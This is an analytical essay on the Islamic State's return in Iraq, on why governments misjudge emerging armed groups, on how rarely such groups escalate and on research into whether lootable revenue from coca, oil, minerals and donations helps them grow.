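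Only two of the prison attacks freed many people. About 100 prisoners escaped from a prison in Tikrit in September 2012 and more than 500 from Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, in July 2013, according to an interview in Musings on Iraq (2013), a blog on the country's politics and security. The Washington Times put the Abu Ghraib figure as high as 800. The captured rosters for Mosul had listed only 1,149 active members, so several hundred experienced men were a large addition. The police recaptured some escapees, including five near Ramadi in January 2013.

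A week after the Abu Ghraib attack, the Institute for the Study of War's *Al Qaeda in Iraq's "Breaking the Walls" Campaign Achieves Its Objectives* (2013) concluded that the group was setting the terms of battle for the first time since 2006. The group had planned and supplied a campaign for a year, which a few isolated cells could hardly have done.

### Fallujah and Mosul

At the end of December 2013 the government cleared a protest camp in Ramadi, the capital of Anbar. Fighting broke out and the army withdrew from the province's cities. Within days the group and local allies had taken Fallujah, about 60 kilometres west of Baghdad. According to a separate post on Musings on Iraq, militants had fired rockets at an army base east of the city and mortars at another to the north almost a year earlier, on 27 January 2013. The post suggests that the "Breaking the Walls" campaign could account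 for much of the violence there at the time.

Most reporters were watching Fallujah, but in May 2014 the Institute for the Study of War identified Ninewa province as the Islamic State's main effort, because the group's own annual reports listed so many operations there.

The attack on Mosul began on 6 June, and by 10 June the army had fled. Most estimates of the attacking force range from 800 to 2,000 men. On paper, the city had nearly 25,000 soldiers and police, but officials later told Reuters that at most 10,000 were there. If the attackers had 1,500 men, the defenders outnumbered them by about 17 to one on paper and at most seven to one in practice. Some of the missing men had deserted or gone to fight in Anbar. Others were "ghost soldiers", who existed only on the payroll or stayed at home and shared their wages with their officers. In November 2014 the new prime minister, Haider al-Abadi,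 said that an investigation had found 50,000 ghost soldiers in four divisions.

The Iraqi government had therefore misjudged its own army as well as its enemy. Anyone who trusted the army's payroll would have had reason to think Mosul was safe, even with an accurate estimate of the group's strength.

### The caliphate's rise and fall

Al-Baghdadi declared a caliphate at the end of June 2014 and shortened the group's name to the Islamic State. At its peak that autumn, it ruled 8 to 11 million people and about 100,000 square kilometres of Iraq and Syria, roughly the area of Iceland. Researchers at King's College London estimated its 2014 income at about $1 billion to $1.9 billion, including one-time seizures of money from captured banks. The Ninewa ledger, which covered a single province, had recorded about $12 million a year.

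In September 2014 the CIA estimated that the group had 20,000 to 31,500 fighters, about twice its earlier estimate. Other estimates from 2014 and 2015 ranged from 9,000 to 200,000 members.

An American-led coalition began bombing the group in August 2014. Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July 2017 after nine months of fighting, and the group lost its last village in Syria, Baghouz, in March 2019. Al-Baghdadi died in an American raid that October.

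The organization survives in small cells in Iraq and Syria, where United Nations monitors estimated in 2025 that it had up to 3,000 fighters. By 2026 its most active branches were in Africa. The Washington Examiner's *ISIS on the march in Nigeria after years on defense* describes one as advancing in Nigeria. Small Wars Journal's *A War Without Headlines* (2026) reports that violence involving another branch has displaced nearly a million people in Mozambique.

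### What officials said and what analysts warned

The table compares reassuring statements by American leaders with warnings from the same periods.

| Period | Reassurance | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2010 | Odierno expects no decline in security during the withdrawal | Brookings, a Washington research institute, expects the deaths of the two leaders to be "serious but not fatal" |
| December 2011–August 2012 | President Barack Obama says the US leaves a "sovereign, stable and self-reliant Iraq" | The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) says the group could return to Mosul and Ramadi |
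| July 2013–January 2014 | Obama, asked about jihadists in Fallujah, speaks of a junior team in professional uniforms | The Institute for the Study of War says the group is again a professional military force and will try to hold territory |
| February–May 2014 | None comparable | The DIA's director says the group will probably try to take territory in Iraq and Syria that year |

The third warning comes from two reports published in October 2013, Lewis's *Al-Qaeda in Iraq Resurgent, Part II* and the Institute for the Study of War's *AQI's "Soldiers' Harvest" Campaign*. The second report examined the first 60 days of the group's next campaign and predicted that the group would try to control important ground.

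From the middle of 2013, the problem was inadequate action more than a failure to recognize the threat. Nobody in the table predicted that Mosul would fall in four days, but the American government did have warnings, including two from its own intelligence agency. The papers for a House hearing in December 2013 included Lewis's *Al-Qaeda in Iraq Resurgent* (2013). That month the United States sent Iraq missiles to use against the group. In May 2014, according to press reports, it turned down a secret Iraqi request for air strikes.

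Late recognition is therefore a better explanation for 2010 to 2012. But it is not clear that stopping the group then would have taken few resources. The United States had hunted it for years with special forces, drones and more than 100,000 troops in Iraq without destroying it, and the last few hundred members of a clandestine group may be the hardest to find. Political measures, such as hiring the Sunni militiamen, would have taken fewer resources, but they depended on Maliki, who had other reasons to distrust the militiamen.

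### Why governments underestimate armed groups

A weak group has good reason to hide what it is building. The 2009 Mosul roster lists 138 people separately, without the usual serial numbers or units. Johnston and colleagues think many were leaders who had taken refuge around Mosul, and that the group left out the details in case the list was captured. A group can also rebuild during a pause in attacks. *Armed groups, ceasefires, and surprises* (Staniland, 2024) describes how Syria's opposition reshaped itself before the offensive that captured much of Aleppo in 2024. Governments can also use a pause this way, as Sri Lanka's did during a ceasefire with the Tamil Tigers.

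Officials also tend to measure what their own forces do. Odierno could count dead and captured leaders, but he had no similar count of contractors still paying the group, which would have been better evidence of whether it could replace those leaders. Low attack figures were also a poor measure of the group's strength, because it had less need to fight soldiers while it was collecting money and murdering militiamen. A murder in Mosul may have looked like a matter for the local police.

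Labels can also delay recognition of a threat. In 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, dismissed Iraq's first insurgents as "dead-enders", which implied that they had no future and would soon run out of men. Calling a group criminal implies that police can deal with it. One analyst told the Washington Examiner that Boko Haram, the older jihadist group in northern Nigeria, had not seemed an international threat partly because it engaged in banditry and raiding. Both labels can be accurate at the time. In 2010 the Islamic State was the remnant of a larger group, and it lived off crime.

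Leaders also have political reasons not to admit a threat. Obama had promised to end the war in Iraq, and Maliki would have had to admit that his treatment of Sunnis was helping the insurgents. Diplomats can be reluctant too. Boeke and de Valk's *The Unforeseen 2012 Crisis in Mali* examines how France and the Netherlands missed the collapse of the Malian state and the jihadist takeover of the north. Ministries and embassies were unwilling to report worrying developments in a country that many regarded as a model democracy. The leading indices of state fragility also made Mali look safe, rating it considerably more stable than its neighbours.

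### Malone on uncertainty

Even an honest government with no reputation to protect has trouble telling which groups are dangerous. Malone (2019) argues in *Insurgency formation and civil war onset* that country-level conditions such as poverty change too slowly to explain when a particular group escalates. She looks instead at how the state and the group respond to each other.

The government chooses its response according to how strong it thinks a group is, but the group knows its own strength much better. If the government's estimate is too low, it sends too few police, and the group has time to recruit. If the estimate is too high, the government uses up forces it needs elsewhere. Malone argues that this misallocation makes civil war more likely. Poor economic conditions and existing conflicts add to the problem by making it harder for the state to detect new groups. Iraq had such a conflict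 next door in Syria and had also lost most of the American intelligence its forces relied on.

The number of armed groups makes the problem worse. The Modern War Institute's *With limited resources to counter violent nonstate armed groups* lists al-Shabaab in Somalia, Tigrayan rebels in Ethiopia and two factions of Boko Haram among the groups competing for American attention in Africa alone.

Suppose a government faces 20 small groups, of which five will become insurgencies if left alone. Malone found that about a quarter of groups that had already turned violent became insurgencies, but the other numbers are invented. The government has five special police teams, and each can break up one group. If it chooses at random, it will stop one or two of the five dangerous groups. Now suppose its analysts correctly flag four of the five, but also flag three of the 15 harmless ones. With seven warnings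 and five teams, the government will on average stop not quite three dangerous groups and miss more than two. The public will later learn that analysts had warned about most of the groups that escaped, but will hear little about the teams that spent a year chasing harmless groups.

### The objection from hindsight

People who study the Islamic State know what it became, so they look for early warnings and find them, but few people collect the warnings about groups that later faded. The DIA, which was right about the Islamic State, had warned in 1997 that the FARC could defeat Colombia's army within five years. In August 2006, a Marine intelligence officer reported that American and Iraqi forces could no longer defeat the insurgency in Anbar. A year later, local tribes had driven al-Qaeda in Iraq out of much of the province.

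Forecasters can also predict a trend correctly but misjudge its speed. An analyst in War on the Rocks admits that his 2020 forecast of foreign jihadists moving to Africa was "a bit overcaffeinated", because they arrived more slowly than he expected. A government that had moved its forces at once would have kept them waiting for years.

The objection is strong, but false alarms are hard to count because a warning that leads to effective action will look wrong afterwards. Colombia rebuilt its army, and the United States sent more troops to Anbar and paid the tribes, so we cannot know whether either forecast would have come true if governments had ignored it. Some of the harmless groups in any list of failed predictions may be harmless because governments acted on the warnings.

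A fairer test would choose the warning signs before looking at the outcome. *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War* (Rubin and Malone, 2024) finds that a group's organization predicts civil war better than support from a foreign state does. The characteristics it considers include a political wing and members with combat experience. In June 2010 the Islamic State had many experienced fighters, a payroll department and a steady income in Mosul, so an analyst using such signs would have rated it as more dangerous than Odierno's figures suggested. The same analyst would have flagged other groups with veterans and good bookkeeping, some of which probably never became a serious threat.

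## How rare escalation is, and what the famous cases hide

When Ernesto "Che" Guevara started a guerrilla war in Bolivia, he had most of the advantages that usually explain why armed groups grow. Blaxland (2018) points out in *Insurgents, Incubation, and Survival* that the country had mountains and forests to hide in, five borders to cross, widespread poverty and a weak military government. Guevara also had sympathizers in the local Communist Party. Bolivian soldiers killed him in 1967, less than a year after he began. If he had won, historians would probably cite the borders and the poverty as reasons for his success.

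Sceptics think that many explanations of escalation suffer from selection on the outcome, which means looking only at cases in which something happened. People study the FARC, the Islamic State and the Medellín cartel because those groups grew, but this hides whether the supposed causes were also present in groups that didn't. Suppose 16 of 20 groups that grew had a safe haven. If 80 of 100 groups that failed also had one, havens were equally common in both, and the comparison gives no evidence that they help groups grow.

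Famous cases can still show that a condition isn't necessary for escalation. Rubin and Malone note that the Shining Path in Peru and the Maoists in Nepal fought civil wars without a foreign sponsor. But we need to look at groups that never escalated to show that a condition isn't enough. The Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian group, had support from Egypt, Iraq and Libya and never fought a civil war.

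Blaxland attributes Guevara's defeat to poor preparation. In a sample of 120 insurgent organizations, he finds that those that prepared longer before fighting also lasted longer once the war began. Almost half had prepared for a year or less, including 34 that had prepared for three weeks or less. But his study measures how long wars last, so it leaves out groups that the police broke up while they were still preparing.

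### Sixteen rebel groups in Uganda

Failed groups are hard to study because they leave few records. The political scientist Janet Lewis, in *How Insurgency Begins*, looked for such groups in Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni seized power in January 1986. Ugandan law grants amnesty to rebels who renounce violence, so former fighters could talk freely. Lewis combined the Amnesty Commission's papers with about 14 months of fieldwork (Larson and Lewis 2014, *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?*). Her research poster, *Initiating Insurgency*, reports that she conducted more than 230 interviews with rebels, soldiers, officials and villagers and collected newspaper reports on armed conflict from 1986 to 2002.

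Lewis counted a group if it had a command structure and had committed, or at least planned, an attack on the state. Sixteen groups met this standard in Museveni's first two decades in power. She called a group viable if it kept a base in Uganda for at least three months with at least 100 troops.

Four groups passed: the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces. None of the other twelve held a base in the country for more than a month or two before the army destroyed the group or drove it across a border.

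Most of this history is missing from the datasets researchers normally use. The Correlates of War dataset includes only the LRA, so anyone relying on it would think that every Ugandan rebellion since 1986 had become a major war. The UCDP/PRIO dataset includes seven of the groups. If all four viable groups are among those seven, the success rate would appear to be 57 percent, compared with 25 percent in the full list.

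The groups that failed started out much like the ones that survived. None of the sixteen had valuable natural resources to loot, and foreign governments gave them little or nothing for at least their first two years. The LRA, later notorious for abducting children, began as a small band that tried to win villagers over with songs.

Larson and Lewis also found no clear link between the counties where rebellions began and rough terrain, nearby borders, poverty, exclusion from government or a weak state presence. With only sixteen rebellions, however, their test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

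Most of the former rebel leaders Lewis interviewed cited the famous example of Museveni, who began his successful rebellion with 26 men. They had asked themselves, "If Museveni could do it, why couldn't I?"

### Why some villages kept quiet

Lewis argues that a new rebel group needs secrecy more than it needs food or recruits. Even a weak army can destroy a few dozen men if it learns who they are and where they sleep. Villagers usually know something about the rebels and have to decide whether to tell the government. They are more likely to keep quiet if they think the rebels can win and expect their neighbours to keep quiet too. They judge both mostly by what their relatives tell them.

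In Larson and Lewis's mathematical model, villagers who have heard the rebels' message keep the secret because others who have heard it would punish an informer, but villagers who haven't heard it inform the government. The rebels' chances therefore depend on how family ties connect people.

Suppose nine villagers are related in a chain, each only to the next. If the rebels know the person at one end, their message takes eight steps to reach everyone, but if they know the person in the middle, it takes only four. If one villager is related to all the others, it takes at most two, whichever villager the rebels know. But if the nine belong to three unconnected families of three and the rebels know someone in only one of them, six villagers never hear the message, and any of them may talk to the army.

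In much of rural Uganda, people marry outside their clan but within their ethnic group, so families tend to be well connected in districts where one group dominates. Larson and Lewis measured diversity as the chance that two residents picked at random belong to different groups. That chance averaged 20 percent where rebels became viable and 47 percent where they failed.

They also compared two groups that began in eastern Uganda in 1987. The Uganda People's Army formed in Teso, where nearly everyone was Iteso. Of 34 villagers Lewis interviewed near its first bases, 28 had first heard of the rebels from someone else in the village. The government's army did not find the rebels' base for months, and by 1989 the group had well over 1,000 men.

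The other group, Fight Obote Back Again (FOBA), formed in nearby Bukedi, where people from three ethnic and language groups speak about ten dialects. Only 16 of 31 villagers there had first heard of the rebels by word of mouth. FOBA's leaders had to walk from village to village explaining themselves, and people reported their meetings to the army. The group probably never had more than 500 fighters. It had a base five kilometres inside Kenya, which let it keep raiding but didn't help it establish itself in Uganda.

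Anger at the government does not explain the difference well. People in Teso often say they rebelled because the government failed to stop devastating cattle raids, but the worst raids came several months after the rebellion began. A historian working backwards from the war could easily mistake these raids, which were a consequence of the war, for its cause.

The evidence for Lewis's explanation is weaker than the evidence for her count. Only four groups became viable, and the interviews took place more than twenty years after the events, when everyone knew how each rebellion had ended. People may also have talked more about the Uganda People's Army because it was larger. Becoming viable did not guarantee victory, and the government had defeated the Uganda People's Army by 1992.

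### Beyond Uganda

Lewis listed 83 armed groups that operated in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. Only 32 percent of them, or about 27 groups, appear in the UCDP/PRIO dataset, as Gjerløw notes in a review of her book. That dataset includes a group only if its fighting has killed at least 25 people in a single year. Lewis found 189 statistical studies of the outbreak of civil conflict in leading political science journals from 2003 to 2019, and 147 of them relied on this dataset or on one of three others that also miss the early stages of a conflict.

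Malone tried to fill the gap for the whole world with her Armed Groups Dataset. *Unmasking Militants* (Malone 2022) presents the dataset, which covers 1970 to 2012 and includes groups that killed very few people. An earlier version in her thesis had 1,582 groups, and the version that Rubin and Malone used has 1,343. They analyzed 1,274 conflicts, each between one group and one state. About 20 percent reached 25 battle deaths in a year, and 6 percent reached 1,000.

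Even this dataset probably misses some groups, because early rebel violence often looks like ordinary crime. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* (2025) gives the example of northern Mozambique, where Islamist insurgents began with months of small, unclaimed attacks that the government dismissed as crime. If they had given up then, researchers might never have counted them as insurgents. If many such groups are missing, escalation is even rarer than Malone's data suggest.

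The size of a group's early attacks does not reliably predict whether it will grow. According to the same article, about 42 percent of the groups in Malone's data that went on to fight a large civil war caused fewer than 25 battle deaths in at least their first year.

### Do nine in ten terrorist groups die within a year?

The best-known figure for terrorist groups comes from the political scientist David Rapoport, who wrote in 1992 that "perhaps as many as 90 percent" last less than a year. Many leading scholars repeated this, often without the "perhaps". Rapoport made the estimate before anyone had compiled a worldwide list of terrorist groups, and in 2004 he limited it to left-wing ones.

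Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, checked that figure against eight datasets. The share of groups that lasted a year or less ranged from 25 to 74 percent and averaged 52 percent. No dataset supported the 90 percent figure, even for left-wing groups.

The lowest figure comes from Seth Jones and Martin Libicki, two RAND researchers who studied 648 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006. Of those that survived their first year, 62 percent did not reach their tenth. Jones and Libicki also found that most of the groups that ended did so because they moved into politics or because police and intelligence services arrested or killed their members. Armies defeated only a few.

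Phillips thinks the datasets disagree partly because researchers define "terrorist group" differently. Short lists are likely to miss groups that disappeared quickly. Long ones may count the same group twice under different names or treat a cell as a separate organization. His 52 percent average is also rough, because three of the eight datasets draw on the same database of attacks. Counting those three as one would lower it to about 46 percent.

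### Why the rates differ

The rates below are hard to compare because each study looks at a different population and a different outcome.

| Study | Groups counted | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 16 rebel groups in Uganda | Held a base for three months with 100 troops | 25% |
| Rubin and Malone | 1,274 conflicts between a group and a state | 25 battle deaths in a year | 20% |
| Rubin and Malone | The same conflicts | 1,000 battle deaths in a year | 6% |
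| Phillips | Terrorist groups in eight datasets | Lasted more than a year | 26–75% |

Survival is also different from escalation, since a terrorist group can set off a bomb every year for two decades and remain a problem for the police. Battle deaths are an imperfect measure too, because they do not show who governs a district. In general, the more developed a group must be before researchers list it, the more often the listed groups will seem to succeed. The high share of insurgent victories in the US Government handbook is one example.

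None of these figures gives a base rate for criminal organizations. The UCDP/PRIO criteria require a political dispute with the state. Three of Phillips's datasets draw on a database of attacks that includes the Medellín and Cali cartels, but a gang that avoids attacking anyone in public would probably never appear in it. The counts of Mexico's 150 cartels and of Medellín's *combos* don't give a base rate either, because they leave out groups that had already collapsed.

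A useful study would begin with all the gangs that formed in a region over some decades, including those that police broke up in their first year. It would also need a measure of political power other than deaths, because the Sicilian Mafia could influence who governed Palermo without fighting a war. Without such a study, nobody can say whether one in ten or one in a thousand trafficking groups comes to control public offices.

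### What a warning sign is worth

The base rate of escalation matters to anyone trying to spot the next Islamic State. Suppose that 5 percent of armed groups escalate, and that a warning sign, such as a steady income, appears in 80 percent of the groups that escalate and 30 percent of those that don't. The table applies these invented numbers to 1,000 groups.

| | Shows the sign | Does not | Total |
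|---|---|---|---|
| Escalates | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Does not escalate | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 325 | 675 | 1,000 |

Of the 325 groups with the sign, 40 escalate, so a group that shows it has about a 12 percent chance of escalating. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.04 ÷ 0.325 ≈ 0.12

The sign is still informative, because a group without it has only about a 1.5 percent chance of escalating. But a historian who studied only the 50 groups that escalated would find the sign in four out of five of them and might greatly overestimate how well it predicts escalation.

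If 20 percent of groups escalated, as in Rubin and Malone's data, the same sign would mean a 40 percent chance of escalation. At the original rate of 5 percent, two independent signs of this quality would raise the chance to about 27 percent, and three to about 50 percent. But real signs are rarely independent. A group with a steady income can also afford trained fighters and good records, so finding all three is weaker evidence than three independent signs would be.

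In Rubin and Malone's data, groups with a foreign sponsor escalated to at least 25 battle deaths a year in 169 of 328 conflicts, or 52 percent. Groups without one did so in 91 of 946, or about 10 percent. Sponsorship therefore looks like a strong warning sign.

But their data do not show whether the sponsor came before the escalation. In another dataset they cite, 64 percent of the sponsored groups that fought civil wars had support before their conflict reached 25 battle deaths in a year. If the same share applied here, a group that had a sponsor while it was still small would have about a 41 percent chance of escalating. Even then, the sponsor may not have caused the escalation, since governments may prefer to back groups that already look strong.

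### When a small chance is enough

A government may still be right to act on a 12 percent chance if the possible harm is large enough. The war between the LRA and the Ugandan government displaced an estimated 1.8 million people, and the rebels abducted roughly 25,000 children. Lewis cites the political theorist Russell Hardin, who thought that stopping the first few cells of the Irish Republican Army might have prevented twenty-five years of violence in Northern Ireland. But officials at the time would have had to identify those cells without Hardin's hindsight.

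In the example above, a government that could not tell which of the 325 groups would escalate would have to act against all of them. If early action works half the time, it prevents 20 escalations. The effort is worthwhile if an escalation costs more than about 16 times as much as acting against one group, and a civil war could easily cost far more.

The calculation changes if early action can backfire. Of the 325 groups, 285 would have stayed small without police action. If a crackdown drove one in fourteen of these to escalate, it would cause about as many escalations as it prevented. Burning villages or arresting every young man in a district could plausibly provoke that many.

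Weak warning signs therefore justify mild measures better than harsh ones. Lewis argues that governments can deter rebellions with good sources of information in the countryside, since people are less likely to start a group if they expect the state to hear about it. A local official whom villagers trust may also learn which of several suspicious groups is recruiting, and does little harm if none is.

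## Does lootable revenue make armed groups grow?

A steady income can be a good warning sign of escalation without being its cause. Money lets an armed group pay more fighters, but a group that is already growing can also seize a mine or force more farmers to pay. Finding that large groups are rich therefore doesn't establish which came first. Loot doesn't seem necessary at the start, since four Ugandan rebel groups in Lewis's study became viable without it. It is less clear whether extra money makes a surviving group stronger.

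Economists have tried to test whether lootable revenue makes armed groups grow by studying increases in revenue that the groups did not cause. For example, a guerrilla front in Colombia cannot change the world price of oil, so if violence in oil towns rises when the price does, the guerrillas' own growth cannot explain the extra money.

### Comparisons between countries

Collier and Hoeffler found that civil wars were more likely to break out in countries that depended heavily on exports of primary commodities, such as oil, minerals and crops. Later studies found similar links for oil, diamonds and drugs. But as Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017) point out in *This mine is mine!*, resource-rich countries also differ from others in their geography, politics and economies, and any of these differences could explain the link. James Fearon, for example, suggested that governments living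 on oil revenue may never build much state capacity. Oil would then cause wars by leaving the government weak, even if rebels received none of the money.

Studies that followed each country over time, which removes the lasting differences between countries, contradicted each other. One found that oil discoveries increased conflict, and another found no effect. The economists Bazzi and Blattman found no link between commodity prices and the outbreak of conflict. *Civil War and Commodity Price Shocks* (2020) used their data and concluded that falling prices cause civil wars, with the strongest effects for farm, forest and fishery products and no clear effect for minerals or oil. National figures may be too coarse, because fighting is often confined to one region of a country, such as the Niger delta in Nigeria.

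Michael Ross, another political scientist, linked oil to the outbreak of wars, and gems from river beds and drugs to longer wars, though a longer war does not necessarily mean a larger rebel army. The pattern makes sense if lootable resources mainly keep weak groups alive. A few men can sell gems from their first week, but they need buyers, pipelines or a friendly mayor to earn anything from oil.

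### Weinstein's warning about rich rebels

In *Inside Rebellion*, Jeremy Weinstein argues that money can damage a group. A leader without money can offer only promises, so most of his recruits believe in the cause and are willing to wait. A leader who can pay immediately also attracts men who only want the pay, and he can't easily tell them from the believers. These opportunists rob civilians and leave when the money runs out. Weinstein contrasts Museveni's poor and fairly disciplined army in Uganda with Renamo, a rebel group in Mozambique that had foreign patrons and became notorious for attacking civilians.

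If he is right, a rich group may grow quickly but find it hard to govern anyone. The PCC has handled a great deal of drug money without falling apart, but it made its rules before the money came. Whether a group makes its rules before it gets rich may therefore matter as much as how much money it has.

### Coca moves to Colombia

For years, planes carried coca paste from Peru and Bolivia to Colombia. When this "air bridge" was disrupted, coca growing moved to Colombia. Angrist and Kugler (2008) used this shift in *Rural Windfall or a New Resource Curse?* to study how a sudden drug boom affects the countryside.

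Rural people gained surprisingly little from the coca boom. The self-employed earned somewhat more and teenage boys worked more. But the rural areas where coca spread became considerably more violent, while violence in cities hardly changed. In the 2007 version of their paper, Angrist and Kugler also report that violence rose more in departments where guerrillas had been active before the boom. The money seems to have led to more violence where a group such as the FARC was already there to collect it.

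However, these findings are about violence, and killings can rise because one group is growing or because two groups are fighting over the same crop.

### Coffee, oil and the price of a recruit

*Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2008) compared about 900 Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005. Violence increased more in places that grew a lot of coffee when its price fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003, and more in places that produced oil when its price rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005. Sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold followed that of oil.

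Their explanation, which they take from a model by Dal Bó and Dal Bó, is that people choose between working and stealing. Coffee needs many workers, so a lower price reduces wages and makes joining an armed group more attractive. Oil needs few workers, so a higher price mostly increases what there is to steal. In the model, people keep joining until a fighter's share of the loot equals what a worker has left after the thefts:

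(*S* ÷ *F*) × (*R* + *w*(*L* − *F*)) = (1 − *S*) × *w*

Here *L* is the number of people in the district and *F* the number who become fighters. Workers earn a wage *w*, owners of land and wells earn *R* in total, and the fighters steal a share *S* of all income. Each extra fighter adds less to *S* than the one before.

The table shows how this would work in an invented district of 1,000 people, assuming that 100 fighters can steal 10 percent of all income and that four times as many can steal twice as much.

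| | At first | Coffee slump | Oil boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly wage | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Owners' income | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fighters | 225 | 400 | 400 |
| Share of income stolen | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Total loot | $191,250 | $160,000 | $320,000 |
| Loot per fighter | $850 | $400 | $800 |

The slump and the boom produce the same number of fighters, but in the slump the group grows while its total loot falls. An armed group can grow because it has more money or because recruits have become cheaper, and a count of attacks isn't enough to tell which happened. Dube and Vargas found that wages fell in the coffee districts and local government revenue rose in the oil districts, which supports both parts of the explanation. Satellite images also showed that coffee farmers had not switched to coca in large numbers.

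Armed groups got money from oil in several ways. Paramilitaries drilled so many holes in Colombia's main pipeline that people called it "the flute". In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of the town budgets. In another, a group forced officials to award contracts to certain firms, then took 30 percent from those firms. Oil is hard to loot, but armed groups can still fund themselves from it by intimidating or bribing mayors.

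The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The 2008 draft estimates that the fall in coffee prices caused 4 percent more guerrilla attacks and 7 percent more paramilitary attacks in the average coffee municipality. In the version published in 2013, those figures are 18 and 31 percent. The estimated increase in paramilitary attacks due to oil barely changed, from 13 to 14 percent.

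### Mines across Africa

Berman and colleagues divided Africa into squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres and tracked violence in each from 1997 to 2010. For each mining area, they compared violence in years when the world price of its main mineral was higher with violence in years when it was lower. After a price increase of one standard deviation, the chance of at least one violent event in a year rose from 16.9 to 22.5 percent. They estimate that the long rise in mineral prices accounts for 14 to 24 percent of the average violence in African countries over the period.

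Much of this violence consisted of riots and protests, from which we can learn little about rebel groups. Berman and colleagues therefore also looked at what individual groups did after winning a battle for a mining area. Each such victory roughly tripled the group's later fighting. This comes closer to showing that money makes groups grow, but it has the original problem again, because a group strong enough to capture a mine may have been about to expand anyway.

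Better evidence comes from rebels' home regions. When the world price of a mineral mined in a group's ethnic homeland rose, the group fought more outside that homeland. Rebels don't set world prices, so their own strength is unlikely to explain the pattern. The location of the fighting also suggests that the money paid for a wider war, rather than only making the mines more worth fighting over.

Berman and colleagues found that foreign-owned mines accounted for most of the mining-related violence. Rebels can earn money from mines they could not run themselves by taking payments from the companies that own them. In 2003 and 2004, for example, the mining company AngloGold Ashanti gave money and transport to a rebel group that controlled a gold district in northeastern Congo.

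### Donations in Pakistan

Pakistan offers a test in which the money comes from charitable donations, not from a mine or crop that groups fight over. The state collects *zakat*, an Islamic levy for the poor, from people whose savings exceed a threshold tied to the price of silver. When silver is expensive, fewer people owe the levy, and Sunni households give more directly to charities. Some of those donations reach terrorist groups. Limodio (2020), in *Financing, Recruitment and Attacks*, found no such response to silver prices among non-Sunni households.

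Limodio (2022), in *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment, and Attacks*, used these shifts to compare groups with different religious affiliations in the same cities. More money in a city led to more attacks there in the same period. Limodio measured recruitment from posts on online forums friendly to jihadists and found that the effect was stronger when groups were recruiting well, which suggests that money and recruits increase attacks more in combination.

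The effect is modest. In one version of the study, *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment and Attacks*, 10 percent more money leads to about 2.5 percent more attacks, an elasticity of 0.25. At that rate, doubling a group's funds would increase its attacks by about 19 percent. Limodio's 2018 draft, which covers 1,545 cities, estimates an elasticity of only 0.08, so doubling the funds would increase attacks by about 6 percent. The groups also reacted to temporary inflows, so they apparently spent much of the money soon after it arrived. A group that does this may become more violent for some months without growing.

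### The stationary bandit

The economist Mancur Olson explained why an armed group might prefer governing people to robbing them. A "roving bandit" takes everything and moves on, while a "stationary bandit" stays and takes a share each year. The stationary bandit also protects the people he taxes from other bandits, because their thefts reduce what he can collect.

Suppose a village produces goods worth $100,000 a year. A gang that takes everything gets $100,000 in the first year, but then villagers leave or hide what they have, and later raids bring in only $10,000 a year. A gang that settles and takes 30 percent gets $30,000 every year. After four years the raiding gang has taken $130,000 and the settled gang $120,000, but after five the totals are $140,000 and $150,000. Settling is therefore more profitable only if the gang expects to stay for at least five years.

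In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) used two minerals from eastern Congo to test when armed groups settle. The price of coltan, a heavy ore used in electronics, rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram in 2000 after Sony announced a new PlayStation that needed it, then collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 and by 2012 was up to six times its earlier level.

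The region had no usable statistics, so ten surveyors reconstructed them for 1995 to 2013. They spent a week in each of 239 villages and asked about the village and the mines nearby, 411 in all. In each village they trained people who knew its history, often elders, and checked their accounts against private household interviews.

### A bag of coltan and two spoonfuls of gold

At average world prices over the period, coltan was worth about 14 cents a gram and gold about $17.40. Porters carry coltan out of the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms, which anyone on the path can see. A full bag would be worth about $10,200. The same value in gold weighs less than 600 grams and would fill about two tablespoons. A miner usually finds between one and ten grams of gold a day and can easily hide it, sometimes by swallowing it.

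With a hypothetical 10% tax, an armed group at a roadblock would earn $675 from a 75-kilogram bag of coltan when the world price is $90 a kilogram, and $4,425 when it is $590, though local prices differed from world prices. The group earns nothing at the roadblock from gold that its guards cannot find, however high the price. To profit from that gold, it has to charge miners for permission to work or tax the villages where their families spend the money.

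The table shows the changes in probability, in percentage points, that the study's estimates imply for a sixfold price rise. The price of gold had risen about that much by 2012, and the price of coltan had at its peak.

| | Coltan | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| One armed group controls the mine | +13 | no clear change |
| It taxes minerals leaving the mine | +11 | no clear change |
| It charges a fee to work there | no clear change | +7 (weak evidence) |
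| One armed group controls the village | no clear change | +22 |
| An armed group provides security in the village | no clear change | +27 |

The mine is on average a ten-hour walk from the village, so an armed group that settles at one is far from the other. The coltan effect came mostly from mines near airstrips, because the roads were bad and coltan left the region by plane.

The boom also brought violence. The share of coltan municipalities that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points for gold municipalities. But many groups then stayed to tax and guard the mines. Armed control of coltan mines took three to six years after the boom to fall back to the level elsewhere. Traders kept buying coltan in the hope that its price would recover, but Sánchez de la Sierra doubts that this explains why the groups stayed so long.

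### Harder taxes, stronger administrations

Higher gold prices made armed groups more likely to tax village markets and to run a tax office. Higher coltan prices, however, led groups to give up tax offices and courts they already had in nearby villages. Groups that can fund themselves from roadblocks have less reason to count villagers and settle their disputes.

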